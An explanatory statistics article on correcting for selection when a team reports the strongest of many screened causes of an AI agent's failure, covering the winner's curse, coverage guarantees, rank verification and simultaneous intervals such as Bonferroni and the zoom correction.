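# Does reporting the strongest of many screened causes of an AI model's failure require a correction for selection?

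## What goes wrong when the strongest of many candidates is reported?

People commonly look for the cause of an AI model's failure by testing many candidate causes. They delete sentences from the prompt, reword an instruction or suppress one of the model's internal features, and for each change they measure how often the failure still happens. They usually lead the write-up with the candidate that has the largest estimated effect, and include a confidence interval to show how uncertain the estimate is.

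Statisticians treat reporting the strongest of many candidates as a problem of selective inference, which means inference about a question chosen after looking at the data. The problem long predates AI. *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (Bakshi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives the most promising treatment in a clinical trial and the top-ranked model on a leaderboard as examples, and notes that ordinary confidence intervals for such winners typically contain the true value less often than their stated confidence level. Whether every such interval needs a correction is less settled. The statisticians Heather Battey and Nancy Reid have argued that inference after a suitable transformation of the data needs no adjustment for selection.

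### A search in which nothing works

Suppose an AI agent, a model that works through a task in many steps with software tools, fails one task in 50% of runs, where a run is one sampled episode on a given prompt. The team testing it has enough past runs to treat the 50% as exact. The team writes 100 edits to the prompt and runs the agent 400 times with each, every run independent of the others. If the agent fails in 188 of the 400 runs with a certain edit, or 47%, the team estimates that the edit lowers the failure rate by 3 percentage points.

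That estimate depends partly on luck, since another 400 runs with the same edit would give a somewhat different count. The standard error, which is the typical size of this variation, is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 400) = 0.025, or 2.5 points. (It is very slightly smaller for edits that lower the failure rate, but 2.5 is close enough throughout.) With 400 runs the estimates follow a bell curve closely, so in 95% of repetitions of the study an edit's estimate lands within 1.96 standard errors, or 4.9 points, of its true effect. The 95% interval therefore extends 4.9 points on either side of the estimate, and for the edit above it runs from −1.9 to 7.9 points. An interval's coverage is how often it contains the true value over repetitions of the study. An unadjusted interval is one computed like this, as if the team had named the edit before it saw any data.

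Now suppose that none of the 100 edits has any effect, so the estimates are pure noise. Most of them land within a few points of zero, but the largest usually does not. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, a page on gwern.net, gives the largest of 100 draws from a bell curve as 2.508 standard errors above the centre on average, which is 6.3 points here. A team that reports its largest estimate will therefore, on average, report a 6.3-point reduction in failures even though no edit has an effect. The unadjusted interval around an estimate of that size runs from 1.4 to 11.2 points, which excludes zero.

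This is the winner's curse. The winner's estimated effect tends to exceed its true effect because luck helped it win. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, trace the idea to a 1971 paper by Capen and colleagues on auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize's value.

The coverage of the winner's interval follows from one multiplication. The interval contains zero only if the largest estimate is below 4.9 points, and for that all 100 estimates must be below 4.9 points. Each one has a 97.5% chance of this, so the chance for all of them together is 0.975^100, or about 8%. (The interval could also miss on the other side, but only if every one of the 100 estimates fell more than 4.9 points below zero, which can be ignored.)

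The same calculation applies to shorter and longer searches. In a University of Washington table, the largest of 10 draws is on average 1.539 standard errors above the centre. For 1,000 draws, SAS's *The asymptotic expected value of the range for normal data* gives an average distance of 6.483 standard errors between the lowest and the highest. By symmetry, the highest is on average half that distance above the centre, or about 3.24 standard errors.

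| Useless edits tried | Winner's average estimate | Coverage of its unadjusted 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 95% |
| 10 | 3.8 points | 78% |
| 100 | 6.3 points | 8% |
| 1,000 | 8.1 points | about 1 in 100 billion |

The overstatement grows slowly with the number of edits, rising by less than 2 points between 100 and 1,000 edits. Coverage still collapses, because the interval extends only 4.9 points below the estimate no matter how many edits are screened. Once the search reaches somewhere between 10 and 100 edits, the strongest edit's estimate is usually more than 4.9 points above zero, so the interval excludes zero.

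More runs per edit do not restore the coverage. With 1,600 runs, the standard error halves to 1.25 points and the winner's average estimate falls to 3.1 points, which is a smaller error. But the interval narrows in the same proportion, so it still contains the true value only 8% of the time.

### An edit named in advance

About 95 of the 100 intervals contain zero, as they should. Of the other five or so, roughly half lie entirely above zero and half entirely below. But the strongest candidate has the highest interval, so its interval lies above zero whenever any of the 100 does, which happens in 92% of studies.

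Suppose the team suspected edit 37 and wrote that down before the first run. Over many repetitions of the study, edit 37's interval contains zero 95% of the time. Edit 37 comes first in 1% of the repetitions, and in those its interval contains zero only 8% of the time. In the other 99% it contains zero 95.9% of the time, which brings the average to 95%. A team that named edit 37 beforehand reports it in every repetition, so its interval is wrong 5% of the time, while a team that reports the winner reports edit 37 only in the 1% of repetitions where its interval is wrong 92% of the time. The two reports can have the same data, formula and edit, but their errors have to be counted over different sets of repetitions.

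Zrnic and Jordan (2022), in *Post-Selection Inference via Algorithmic Stability*, explain that the guarantee of an ordinary 95% confidence interval assumes a fixed target. When a researcher picks the largest observed effect, the interval's target is random, because the data determine which effect is picked. If the researcher fixes the target before seeing the data, Zrnic and Jordan's method produces the ordinary interval.

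Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2023), in *Inference on Winners*, stress that the winner's curse appears even when every estimate is unbiased, as in a randomised trial, because a chooser is most likely to pick an option when its estimate happens to be too high. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, explain that the maximum is a convex function, so by Jensen's inequality the largest estimate is, on average, at least as large as the largest true effect, and therefore at least as large as the true effect of whichever option won. In the running example, each edit's estimate averages zero, but the largest estimate averages 6.3.

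### When something does work

A search in which no candidate has an effect is a harsh test. Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference conditional on selection*, simulated searches in which they varied the true effect of one candidate. They drew estimates for 100 candidates, each with a standard error of 1, picked the largest, and computed an ordinary 90% interval for it. Ninety-nine candidates had a true effect of zero, and the other had a true effect of 0, 3.5 or 7 standard errors (0, 8.75 or 17.5 points in the running example). They generated 2,000 datasets for each of these three effect sizes.

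| True effect of the one real candidate | Coverage of the winner's 90% interval |
|---|---|
| 0 (no signal) | 0.0085 |
| 3.5 standard errors (medium) | 0.779 |
| 7 standard errors (strong) | 0.888 |

The first figure means that 17 of the 2,000 intervals contained the true value. The multiplication above predicts about 12, using 0.95 instead of 0.975 because these are 90% intervals. The difference is small enough to be due to chance. The last figure is close to the stated 90%.

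A strong signal nearly removes the problem because chance then has little influence on which candidate wins. The best of 99 useless candidates typically reaches about 2.5 standard errors. A candidate with a true effect of 7 standard errors will beat that in practically every repetition, so its interval is effectively the same as if the team had named it in advance.

At intermediate strengths, the coverage is an average over two very different situations. In a further simulation by Neufeld and colleagues, the real candidate had a true effect of 4 standard errors, and the ordinary 90% interval for the winner had an overall coverage of 0.852. When the real candidate won, which the figures imply happened about 91% of the time, coverage was 0.936. This is above 90% because the real candidate mostly lost in the repetitions where its interval would have been too low. When a useless candidate won,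 coverage was 0, because its estimate had to be far too high to beat a rival with a large real effect. The shortfall from 90% therefore comes from the studies that also name the wrong cause.

Extra runs do help when the effect is real. If an edit truly cuts failures by 8.75 points, its effect is 3.5 standard errors above zero with 400 runs and about 7 with 1,600. Quadrupling the runs would therefore move a team from the middle row of the table to the bottom one.

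What matters, then, is how widely the true effects differ compared with the noise in the estimates. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, derive a formula for this. Let *e* be the standard error of each estimate, *s* the standard deviation of the true effects across candidates, and κ the average largest value among that many standard bell-curve draws, which for 100 candidates is the 2.508 from before. If the true effects also follow a bell curve and the errors are independent, the winner's estimate is too high by

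κ × *e*² / √(*s*² + *e*²)

on average. In the running example *e* is 2.5 points. With *s* = 0 the formula returns the familiar 6.3 points, all of it luck. If the true effects vary as much as the noise does (*s* = 2.5), the winner's estimate averages 8.9 points above the mean edit and half of that is luck. With *s* = 5 the winner stands 14 points above the mean, and luck accounts for 2.8.

Real searches fall throughout this range. Hu and Tang had small Qwen language models rewrite their own instructions, four rewrites at a time, and then scored the rewrites on test items not used to choose among them. When they used only 16 items to pick the winner, its lead over the average rewrite in its round was 1% to 51% as large on the other items as on those 16, depending on the model and the task. In a separate set of 72 first-round decisions to adopt a rewrite, the measured gain was too high by an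 average of 9.1 points with 16 items, 3.2 with 64 and 0.1 with 256.

Selection inflates the top score less on public leaderboards. Xu and colleagues looked at 173 models on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software-engineering tasks, and estimated that the top score of 79.2% was about 0.9 points too high. That is roughly half the standard error of such a score, compared with 2.5 standard errors in the search where every candidate is useless. The inflation is smaller because few of the 173 models are close enough to the top to compete for first place, and because all the models attempt the same tasks, so their chance errors are partly shared. Still, 0.9 points is not trivial on that leaderboard, since 7 of the 13 new records in 2025 beat the previous record by less.

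A winner can also disappoint for reasons other than selection. Andrews and colleagues reanalysed JOBSTART, an American trial of job training for high-school dropouts at 13 sites in the 1980s. One site, in San Jose, raised earnings over two years by more than $6,500 per person, while the other twelve showed little effect. A later attempt to copy its programme at 12 new sites found an effect of −$1,135. In simulations based on the original trial's estimates, the winning site's estimated effect was too high about 85% of the time, and 95% intervals contained the true effect only about 80% of the time. But correcting for selection in the actual data barely changed the results, because San Jose's estimate was so far above the rest. Andrews and colleagues concluded that the winner's curse alone could not explain the failed replication, though they had to reconstruct the standard errors, which the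 original study never published. The curse is a tendency over many studies, and how badly it affects a particular winner depends on how close the other candidates came. Berman and colleagues likewise found in simulations that the uncorrected estimate did best when the treatments differed greatly, and that corrections helped when the treatments were similar.

### Two versions of one result

Suppose the team searches over 100 edits, with 400 runs each, and the largest estimated reduction is 10 points, which exceeds 6.3 points. This estimate is four standard errors above zero, and its unadjusted 95% interval runs from 5.1 to 14.9 points. The runner-up's estimate is 9 points in case A and 5 points in case B, and the other 98 estimates are lower still. Nobody knows the true effects.

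It is not plausible in either case that all the edits are useless, since the best of 100 useless edits would reach 10 points in only about 0.3% of studies. Luck may still have decided which edit came first, and it may account for some of the 10 points. If the true effects of the top two edits were exactly equal to their estimates, a repeat of the study would put the runner-up ahead of the winner about 39% of the time in case A and about 8% of the time in case B. The unadjusted interval is the same in both cases because it uses only the winner's own 400 runs. Simultaneous intervals, which are wider to allow for the number of edits tested, do not depend on the runner-up's estimate either. Conditional intervals do depend on it, because they allow for the winner having been chosen for its top score.

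## What exactly is being claimed about the reported cause?

In both cases A and B, the team would probably write that the strongest cause of the failure is X, where X is the edit with the 10-point estimate. Readers could interpret that sentence in at least four ways.

| What the team may mean | What would make it wrong |
|---|---|
| X lowers the failure rate by about 10 points | X's true effect lies outside the reported interval |
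| X has the largest true effect of the 100 edits | Another edit has a true effect at least as large |
| At least one of the 100 edits has an effect | None of them has any effect |
| Searches like this one find edits worth a certain number of points on average | The true effects of the edits that win such searches have a different average |

Suppose X really lowers failures by 6 points and another edit lowers them by 8. Then at least one edit matters, but X is not the strongest, and an interval for X's effect that starts at 7 points excludes the true value.

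### Claims that do not depend on which edit won

The easiest claim to support is that at least one edit matters. This claim is about all 100 edits together, so it doesn't depend on which one ranks first, and it is false only if every edit is useless. Both cases support it, because the best of 100 useless edits would very rarely reach 10 points.

This claim can hold even when no edit stands out. The average of the 100 estimates would have a standard error of 2.5/√100 = 0.25 points, so an average of 1 point would be four standard errors above zero. Some of the edits would then almost certainly work, even if the largest estimate were an unremarkable 7 points and nobody could tell which edits worked.

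A claim about the search procedure also does not specify which cause wins. Suppose a company sells a tool that screens 100 edits for each failure and recommends the best one. A buyer who plans to adopt every recommendation wants to know how far failure rates will fall on average, and does not care which edit wins for a given failure. An overestimate of one winner's effect can cancel an underestimate of another's in that average. Hu and Tang's formula gives an average of this kind, so a correction based on it may be far off for any one edit.

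### Being right about X, or right on average

The claim that X lowers failures by about 10 points is about a specific edit. Statisticians disagree about which hypothetical repetitions of the study should count when they judge the confidence interval for that effect.

Unconditional coverage is the share of all repetitions in which the winner's interval contains the winner's true effect, where the winner can be a different edit each time. Conditional coverage is the same share, counted only over the repetitions in which one particular edit wins. A method has 95% conditional coverage if this share is at least 95% for every edit that could win. In the search where all 100 edits are useless, the two kinds of coverage are equal because the edits are interchangeable, but they can differ when the edits have different true effects.

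Teams often report several winners. For this situation, the statisticians Benjamini and Yekutieli introduced the false coverage rate in 2005. It is the proportion of reported intervals that miss their true values, averaged over many studies. If a team reports five edits and one of the five intervals misses, the proportion for that study is 20%. Bakshi and colleagues note that the rate equals one minus the unconditional coverage averaged over the winners. With a single winner, it is the share of studies in which the interval misses.

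Conditional coverage implies unconditional coverage, and the proof takes one line. Let *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on be the chances that candidates 1, 2 and so on win, and let *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on be the coverage of the interval when they do. If every *c* is at least 0.95, the overall coverage is

*c*₁*p*₁ + *c*₂*p*₂ + … ≥ 0.95 × (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + …) = 0.95,

since some candidate always wins. The reverse does not hold, because high coverage for a frequent winner can make up for low coverage for a rare one.

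Neufeld and colleagues showed this in their simulation with one real effect of 4 standard errors. They used 90% Bonferroni intervals, a kind of simultaneous interval.

| Repetitions counted | Coverage of the winner's Bonferroni interval |
|---|---|
| All | 0.983 |
| Those in which the real candidate won | 1.00 |
| Those in which a useless candidate won | 0.811 |

Overall, the Bonferroni intervals missed much less often than the stated rate of one in ten. But nearly all the misses fell in the roughly 9% of studies that named the wrong candidate, where nearly one interval in five missed. This was still a large improvement over the ordinary interval, which missed every time in those studies. Bakshi and colleagues saw the same pattern with a newer method for unconditional coverage, which fell short of its stated coverage when they counted only the studies with a given set of winners.

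Neufeld and colleagues therefore argue that researchers should aim for conditional coverage. In their example, a government adopts whichever of several social programmes did best in a trial. If the interval for that programme's effect has only unconditional coverage, the government will be overconfident about the effect precisely when it has adopted an inferior programme. They also argue that it is not clear how to test whether the chosen programme has any effect using a guarantee that averages over different choices. With a conditional interval, the researcher can check whether the interval contains zero.

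They also concede that requiring conditional coverage can remove nearly all power, the chance of detecting a real effect. This happens when the top two candidates are close, as in case A, because a conditional interval can then become extremely wide. They write that unconditional coverage may be the more realistic goal in such situations.

Goeman and Solari (2022), in *On Selecting and Conditioning in Multiple Testing and Selective Inference*, object to the conditional approach on broader grounds. They use p-values to show how conditioning loses information. A p-value is the chance of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no effect. If a researcher follows up only candidates with a p-value below 0.5, conditioning on that choice means dividing each remaining p-value by 0.5, so 0.04 becomes 0.08. Evidence used to choose a candidate no longer counts in its favour. Goeman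 and Solari think choosing and testing should be judged as one procedure, because the same researcher controls both. Judged that way, any conditional method can be matched or beaten by an unconditional one that makes at least as many discoveries with the same limit on the overall error rate. They call this mathematically trivial, since a conditional guarantee already implies the unconditional one, and dropping the conditional guarantee can only make more information available.

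That is a good argument for a team whose output is a list of edits that work. It does not address the complaint about being wrong twice, which concerns how the errors are spread, because Goeman and Solari hold only the overall error rate fixed. For Bakshi and colleagues, the choice between a conditional and an unconditional guarantee depends on the question. If a trial picks drug A and doctors want to know how well drug A works, they need a conditional guarantee. If the question is about the winning treatment, whichever it happens to be, an unconditional guarantee may be enough. A safety team is closer to the first case when it publishes a figure for X that other people will use to decide whether to adopt X.

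### Is X really the strongest?

Under fairly mild conditions, the team can test the claim that X has the largest true effect by comparing X with the runner-up alone, using the same test it would use if there had been only two edits. This is true even though the claim compares X with 99 other edits and so might seem to need the heaviest correction.

Gutmann and Maymin (1987), in *Is the Selected Population the Best?*, proved this for independent, normally distributed estimates with the same standard error. Suppose a researcher declares the top candidate the best of all only if an ordinary two-sided test finds a difference between the top two estimates at the 5% level. The researcher will then make a wrong declaration at most 5% of the time, however many candidates there were.

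To see why the threshold doesn't depend on the number of edits screened, suppose two edits tie for the largest true effect and the other 98 have far smaller effects. The top two estimates differ by more than 1.96 standard errors of their difference in 5% of studies, and in those the team wrongly declares a single best edit. If all 100 edits tie instead, the highest estimate goes up because there are more chances to be lucky, but so does the second highest, and a large gap between them becomes rarer. Gutmann and Maymin proved that the false-claim rate is highest when two edits tie and the rest are infinitely far below them. In the running example, when all 100 edits are useless, the calculated rate is about 4 false claims in 100,000 studies. The unadjusted interval for X's effect would wrongly exclude zero in 92% of the same studies.

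The test has to be two-sided because either of the top two edits could have come first. A one-sided test at the 5% level requires a lead of only 1.645 standard errors, and in a two-way tie one edit or the other would have such a lead 10% of the time. Using a two-sided test is the only correction for selection that the comparison needs. *Selective inference is easier with p-values* (2024) shows that, with two candidates, a one-sided test is enough if the researcher claims only that the winner is at least as good as the other, since in an exact tie that claim is true whichever wins.

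*Rank Verification for Exponential Families* (Hung and Fithian, 2016) extends the result beyond bell curves under two conditions. The part of the probability formula that does not involve the unknown effects must treat all candidates alike, and it must never grow when the counts become more uneven while their total stays the same, a property called Schur-concavity. Both conditions hold when the edits are independent, each has the same number of runs, and every run either fails or does not. The right comparison is then Fisher's exact test, a standard test for two proportions. Hung and Fithian also show that the overall error rate is below the stated 5%. Leaving exact ties aside, the team can make a false claim only when the best edit does not rank first in the data, and with *n* edits the best one ranks first at least 1/*n* of the time. The error rate is therefore at most 5% × (1 − 1/*n*),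 which is 2.5% for two edits and 4.95% for 100.

The main example is a 2016 poll of 890 Iowa Republicans, in which Donald Trump had 276 supporters, Ted Cruz had 214, and the other candidates had fewer. If Trump and Cruz had really been level, the probability of a split at least this uneven among their 490 supporters would have been 0.006, so Trump's lead was real by this test. The ordinary interval for the top two also gives a lower limit for Trump's lead over the whole field. He had at least 7.5% more support than any rival, or at least 10.8% more by a more exact calculation. A researcher can then compare second with third, and so on down the list, stopping at the first comparison that fails. In Iowa, this confirmed the first four places and stopped at a tie for fifth.

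In the running example, the standard error of the difference between two edits is √2 × 2.5 = 3.54 points, so X needs a lead of 6.9 points to support the claim that it is the strongest. Its lead is 1 point in case A (0.28 standard errors) and 5 points in case B (1.41 standard errors). Neither lead is large enough, although both cases support the claim that at least one edit works. If the leads stayed the same size, the team would need about 770 runs per edit in case B and about 19,000 in case A to show that X is the strongest.

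Searching more edits makes it harder to show that X is the strongest, because the runner-up's estimate tends to be higher, even though the number of edits does not enter the test. If one edit out of 100 works, the highest estimate among the 99 useless ones averages 6.3 points, so the working edit typically needs an estimate of about 13.2 points to be 6.9 ahead. In a search over 10 edits, it would need about 10.6.

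A team can easily break the requirement that every edit has the same number of runs. It might, for example, give 1,600 runs to promising edits and 100 to the others. Goldwasser, Fithian and Hooker (2025), in *Gaussian Rank Verification*, show how badly the comparison with the runner-up can then fail. In their example, four of five candidates have very precise estimates, while the fifth has a noisy estimate and, by a small margin, the largest true value. When the noisy estimate happens to come out low, one precise candidate wins and beats another with a p-value of 2 × 10⁻⁹, even though the noisy candidate is the best. At the 5% level, the test's error rate in this example is at least 34.4%. Their replacement tests the winner against every rival and uses the largest p-value, which is 0.42 in the same example. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (2024) uses this approach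 to check rankings of the inputs that matter most to a machine-learning model.

Estimates may also be correlated, for instance when a team tries every edit on the same set of tasks. *Powerful rank verification for multivariate Gaussian data with any covariance structure* (Sood, 2025) covers this case, with the Chatbot Arena leaderboard of 206 language models as a motivating example. The team divides X's lead over each rival by the standard error of that difference. If the smallest result is above 1.96, the team can call X the strongest. The smallest result may come from the runner-up or from a lower-ranked edit with a noisier estimate. Tukey's test, the standard simultaneous method for comparing candidates, requires a lead that grows with the number of candidates. Sood proves that the newer procedure confirms the winner whenever Tukey's test does, and sometimes when it does not.

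### The cost of choosing the wrong edit

A team may not care whether X is the strongest cause if the alternative is only slightly stronger. Berman and colleagues distinguish three easily confused quantities. The first is the error for the chosen option, its estimate minus its true effect. The second is the error relative to the best option, the same estimate minus the largest true effect. The third is regret, the largest true effect minus the chosen option's true effect.

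If edit X has an estimated effect of 10 points and a true effect of 6, and the best edit has a true effect of 8, then the error about X is 4 points, the error relative to the best edit is 2, and the regret from choosing X is 2. The regret always equals the error about the chosen edit minus the error relative to the best edit. A method can therefore do well on one of these measures and badly on another. For example, an estimate of 8 for X would equal the best edit's true effect but would still be 2 points too high for X.

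Regret depends only on which edit the team picks. If the team still adopts X, lowering the 10-point estimate or widening its interval does not reduce regret. Berman and colleagues therefore recommend choosing by the uncorrected estimates, which use all the data to find the best option, even where they recommend a correction for estimating that option's effect. In their simulations, no single method was best for every purpose.

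Correcting for selection can even make a decision harder. Berman and colleagues discuss experiments in which a challenger competes with a version already in use. Removing the bias from the winner's estimate usually makes the estimate more variable, and it may become too variable for the experimenter to tell whether the challenger is worth adopting. A safety team would face this problem when deciding whether to replace a working prompt.

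In Case A, the team cannot say whether X or the runner-up is stronger, and an explanation of the failure that depends on X being the main cause would be premature. But if the true effects were 9 points for X and 10 for the runner-up, adopting X would leave the failure rate only 1 percentage point higher than adopting the runner-up would.

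## How do simultaneous intervals allow for the search?

The team still needs an interval for X's effect that accounts for having tested the other 99 edits. One option is to use simultaneous intervals, which are widened so that all 100 contain their true effects in at least 95% of studies.

If all 100 intervals are right in a study, the team can't pick a wrong one. The reported interval can therefore miss only in a study where at least one of the 100 misses, which happens at most 5% of the time. This holds whether the team picks the largest estimate or the edit that is easiest to explain, even if it decides after seeing all the results. Berk, Brown and colleagues (2013), in *Valid post-selection inference*, base their whole method on this step, which they call "trivial but not immediately obvious".

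*Valid Post-selection Inference in Assumption-lean Linear Regression* (2018) also proves the converse, that intervals which are safe under every selection rule must be simultaneous. García Rasines gives a short proof in the lecture slides *Selective Inference*. The proof uses a hypothetical analyst who knows the true effects and, whenever any interval misses, picks an edit whose interval misses. This analyst reports a wrong interval in every study where at least one interval is wrong. To hold that error rate to 5%, all the intervals have to be right together 95% of the time. No real team could follow this rule, because it would need to know the true effects already. A team that always reports the largest estimate may therefore need less protection.

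### The Bonferroni correction

The simplest simultaneous intervals use the fact that the chance of at least one of several errors is no more than the sum of their separate chances. If each of 100 intervals has a 0.05% chance of missing the true value, the chance that any of them misses is at most 100 × 0.05% = 5%. So the team computes 99.95% intervals instead of 95% ones. On a bell curve, these extend 3.48 standard errors to either side instead of 1.96, or 8.7 points instead of 4.9. X's interval widens from 5.1 to 14.9 points to 1.3 to 18.7 points, which still excludes zero.

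When all 100 edits are useless, the winner's interval now contains zero in 97.5% of studies, up from 8%. The figure is above 95% because half of the 5% error allowance covers estimates that are too low, and the winner's estimate rarely is. A team that only wants a lower limit can apply the full 5% to estimates that are too high. The multiplier is then 3.29, and the team can say that X lowers failures by at least 1.8 points.

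The multiplier grows slowly with the number of candidates. The table again uses 400 runs per candidate and an estimate of 10 points. A team that screens a model's internal features might run a search as large as the largest one in the table.

| Candidates | Multiplier | Interval for an estimate of 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.96 | 5.1 to 14.9 |
| 10 | 2.81 | 3.0 to 17.0 |
| 100 | 3.48 | 1.3 to 18.7 |
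| 1,000 | 4.06 | −0.1 to 20.1 |
| 10,000 | 4.56 | −1.4 to 21.4 |
| 30,000 | 4.79 | −2.0 to 22.0 |

The multiplier grows slowly because the tails of a bell curve thin out fast. Moving the limit from 3.48 to 4.06 standard errors makes an interval ten times less likely to miss the true value. For large searches, the multiplier grows roughly like the square root of the logarithm of the number of candidates.

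These intervals rely on the far tails of the bell curve, where it is least accurate, especially when failures are very rare or nearly certain. Zrnic and Fithian (2022), in *Locally Simultaneous Inference*, therefore also describe intervals that don't use the bell curve. One uses Hoeffding's inequality, which requires only that each run's outcome lies between 0 and 1. For 100 edits, it gives a half-width of √(ln(2/0.0005) / (2 × 400)), or 10.2 points, so X's interval would just include zero. Zrnic and Fithian note that tighter inequalities exist.

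### When candidates share their luck

The Bonferroni correction is valid however the candidates' errors are related. When the errors are independent, its intervals are barely wider than necessary, because the exact multiplier for 100 candidates is 3.47 and Bonferroni's is 3.48. The intervals are wider than they need to be when the errors are correlated. If all 100 estimates were off by the same amount in the same direction, there would be only one chance to be wrong, and a multiplier of 1.96 would be enough.

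The max-t method accounts for correlation between the errors. Suppose the team ran every edit on the same set of tasks. It draws a new set at random from those tasks, allowing repeats, and keeps all 100 edits' results for each drawn task together. It then recomputes each edit's effect, subtracts the original estimate and divides by the standard error. The team records the largest of these 100 standardised errors, ignoring signs. After a few thousand rounds, it uses the 95th percentile of the recorded errors as the multiplier for every interval. If the team knows how the errors are correlated, it can simulate them instead of resampling.

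Estimated effects can easily be correlated. The running example treats the 50% baseline failure rate as exact, but suppose the team had estimated it from another 400 runs. If that estimate were too high by chance, every edit would look better than it is. Because they share a baseline, any two estimated effects would have a correlation of 0.5, and the multiplier for 100 edits would be 3.30. With a correlation of 0.9, which might occur if the edits were near-identical rewordings tried on the same tasks, it would be 2.67. So moderate correlation reduces the multiplier only a little, and the reduction is substantial only when the candidates are nearly copies of one another.

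### Choosing a whole regression model

Teams can also look for causes with a regression instead of testing edits one at a time. Suppose a team records 20 features of each run, such as prompt length and the number of tools available, and fits a linear equation that predicts a score for how badly the run went. The team tries several subsets of the features, keeps one equation, and reports that equation's strongest coefficient.

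The search covers far more coefficients than there are features, because a feature's coefficient means something different in each equation. Berk and colleagues give the example of predicting who buys a high-tech gadget. Younger people might be less likely to buy it overall, but more likely than older people with the same income. Adding income to the equation would then change the sign of the coefficient on age. With *p* features, each one appears in 2^(*p*−1) possible equations, so there are *p* × 2^(*p*−1) coefficients. For 20 features, that is about 10.5 million.

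Berk and colleagues construct 95% intervals that hold simultaneously for every coefficient in every equation the team could choose. They find the 95th percentile of the largest standardised error across all these coefficients, and multiply each standard error by it. The intervals are valid however the team chose its equation, even if it looked at plots and changed its mind. The equation doesn't have to be correct either, since each interval is for the coefficient in the best linear approximation that uses those features. The method assumes normally distributed noise of constant size, and needs a separate valid estimate of that size.

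For 20 features and a known noise level, the multiplier lies between 3.02 and 5.60. The lower figure applies when the feature columns in the data are orthogonal. A feature's coefficient is then the same in every equation, so there are only 20 coefficients to cover. The upper figure comes from Scheffé's method, which covers every possible weighted combination of the features. As the number of features *p* grows, the multiplier for orthogonal columns grows like √(2 ln *p*), but for some other data it grows much faster, in proportion to √*p*. A team can avoid this faster growth by limiting in advance how many features an equation may contain. *Rank-Extreme Association of Gaussian Vectors and Low-Rank Detection* (2013) shows that under a fixed limit the growth is again of the order of √(ln *p*).

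Naming the suspected cause in advance doesn't always remove the need for a correction. A team might commit to one feature, then try different sets of other features as controls and keep the equation in which the chosen feature looks strongest. Berk and colleagues construct data for which this choice of controls alone requires a multiplier of about 0.64 × √*p* when *p* is large.

García Rasines calls the method "necessarily conservative" because it protects against every selection rule, including rules that make little sense. A team that picks its equation for overall fit will usually get wider intervals than it needs. But a team that picks the equation containing the most significant coefficient does need the full width. Berk and colleagues call this "significance hunting" and suspect that some real analyses come close to it. A team looking for the strongest cause of a failure is probably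 doing something similar.

### Candidates that never had a chance

Unlike the Bonferroni correction, locally simultaneous inference, the method in Zrnic and Fithian's 2022 paper, allows only for candidates that could plausibly have won.

The team splits its 5% error allowance, using perhaps 0.5% to decide which edits could plausibly have won and 4.5% for the final interval. For 100 edits, simultaneous intervals with a 0.5% error rate have a half-width of about 10.1 points. The team keeps every edit whose estimate is within four half-widths, or 40.6 points, of the winner's. Two half-widths allow for error in the winner's and the rival's estimates, one for each, and the other two allow for error in their new estimates if the study were repeated. An edit that trails by more than the total had no realistic chance of winning. The team then applies a simultaneous correction to the remaining edits,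 but uses the ordinary simultaneous interval if that is narrower.

*A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) improves on this with the zoom correction. For each possible set of true effects, the method tests whether the observed estimates would be surprising. The interval consists of every value of the winner's effect that belongs to at least one unsurprising set. A candidate far below the best gets a very wide margin of error, half its distance from the best, so it uses almost none of the 5% error allowance and leaves nearly all of it for candidates near the top. In the version that makes no assumption about how the errors are related, the upper end of the interval improves on Bonferroni once some candidate trails the winner by more than two Bonferroni half-widths. The lower end gets more protection because of the winner's curse, so it improves only once a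 candidate trails by more than four. Otherwise, the interval matches Bonferroni's.

Neither method would usually help the team with edit X. The zoom correction would improve the upper end only if some edit trailed X by more than 17.4 points, meaning that it raised the failure rate by at least 7.4 points. Even then the gain can be small. If 50 of the 100 edits had raised the failure rate by 30 points, the zoom interval would run from 1.8 to 18.2 points instead of 1.3 to 18.7, because the multiplier for 50 candidates is only slightly lower than the one for 100. Locally simultaneous inference would not drop any of those 50 edits, since they trail X by only 40 points.

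Both methods give much narrower intervals than Bonferroni when only a few candidates are left. With 40,000 runs per edit, the standard error would be 0.25 points. If X stood at 10 points and the other 99 were all close to zero, X would be the only plausible winner. The zoom multiplier would then be 1.96, the same as with no search. Locally simultaneous inference would give 2.00, because it has already used part of its allowed error rate, and Bonferroni would still give 3.48.

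Zrnic and Fithian give an example with 1,000 time steps in which the aim was to cover every point above a threshold. They report that the locally simultaneous band was about 1.5 times narrower than the ordinary simultaneous one. They later applied the zoom correction to 2024 Chatbot Arena data to find which language models could be the best. When models were ranked by win rate, the Bonferroni correction left nine candidates and the zoom correction left six. When they were ranked by a strength score estimated from the head-to-head votes, Bonferroni left two and the zoom correction left only ChatGPT-4o.

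Locally simultaneous inference also requires the team to fix its selection rule in advance. If the team promises to report the largest effect but then reports the third largest because it makes a better story, a Bonferroni interval is still valid, but a locally simultaneous interval designed for the largest effect may not be. Zrnic and Fithian acknowledge that the older methods are safer against choices that readers can't see.

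Perry, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Infer-and-widen, or not?*, criticise corrected intervals for a different kind of waste. Many, including Bonferroni's, are still centred on the winner's inflated estimate, so they must be wide enough to make up for the bias. For the winner's curse, Perry and colleagues found that a leading method of this kind gave wider intervals than an alternative not centred on the biased estimate. Even the narrowest valid interval with the biased centre can be wider than the alternative.

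### Do these methods punish thorough searching?

Simultaneous intervals seem to penalize thoroughness, because if two teams had identical data on edit X, the one that also tested 99 other edits would have to report a wider interval for X.

When the candidates really differ, searching more widely tends to leave teams with more to report. Take Hu and Tang's model again, with 400 runs per edit, and suppose the true effects average zero, with a standard deviation of 5 points.

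| Edits searched | Winner's average estimate | Winner's average true effect | Average lower end of its Bonferroni interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −4.9 |
| 10 | 8.6 | 6.9 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 14.0 | 11.2 | 5.3 |
| 1,000 | 18.1 | 14.5 | 8.0 |

The longer search finds a stronger edit, and the team can make a stronger claim about it even after the correction. If none of the edits works, the lower end of the interval averages −2.4 points for a search over 100 edits.

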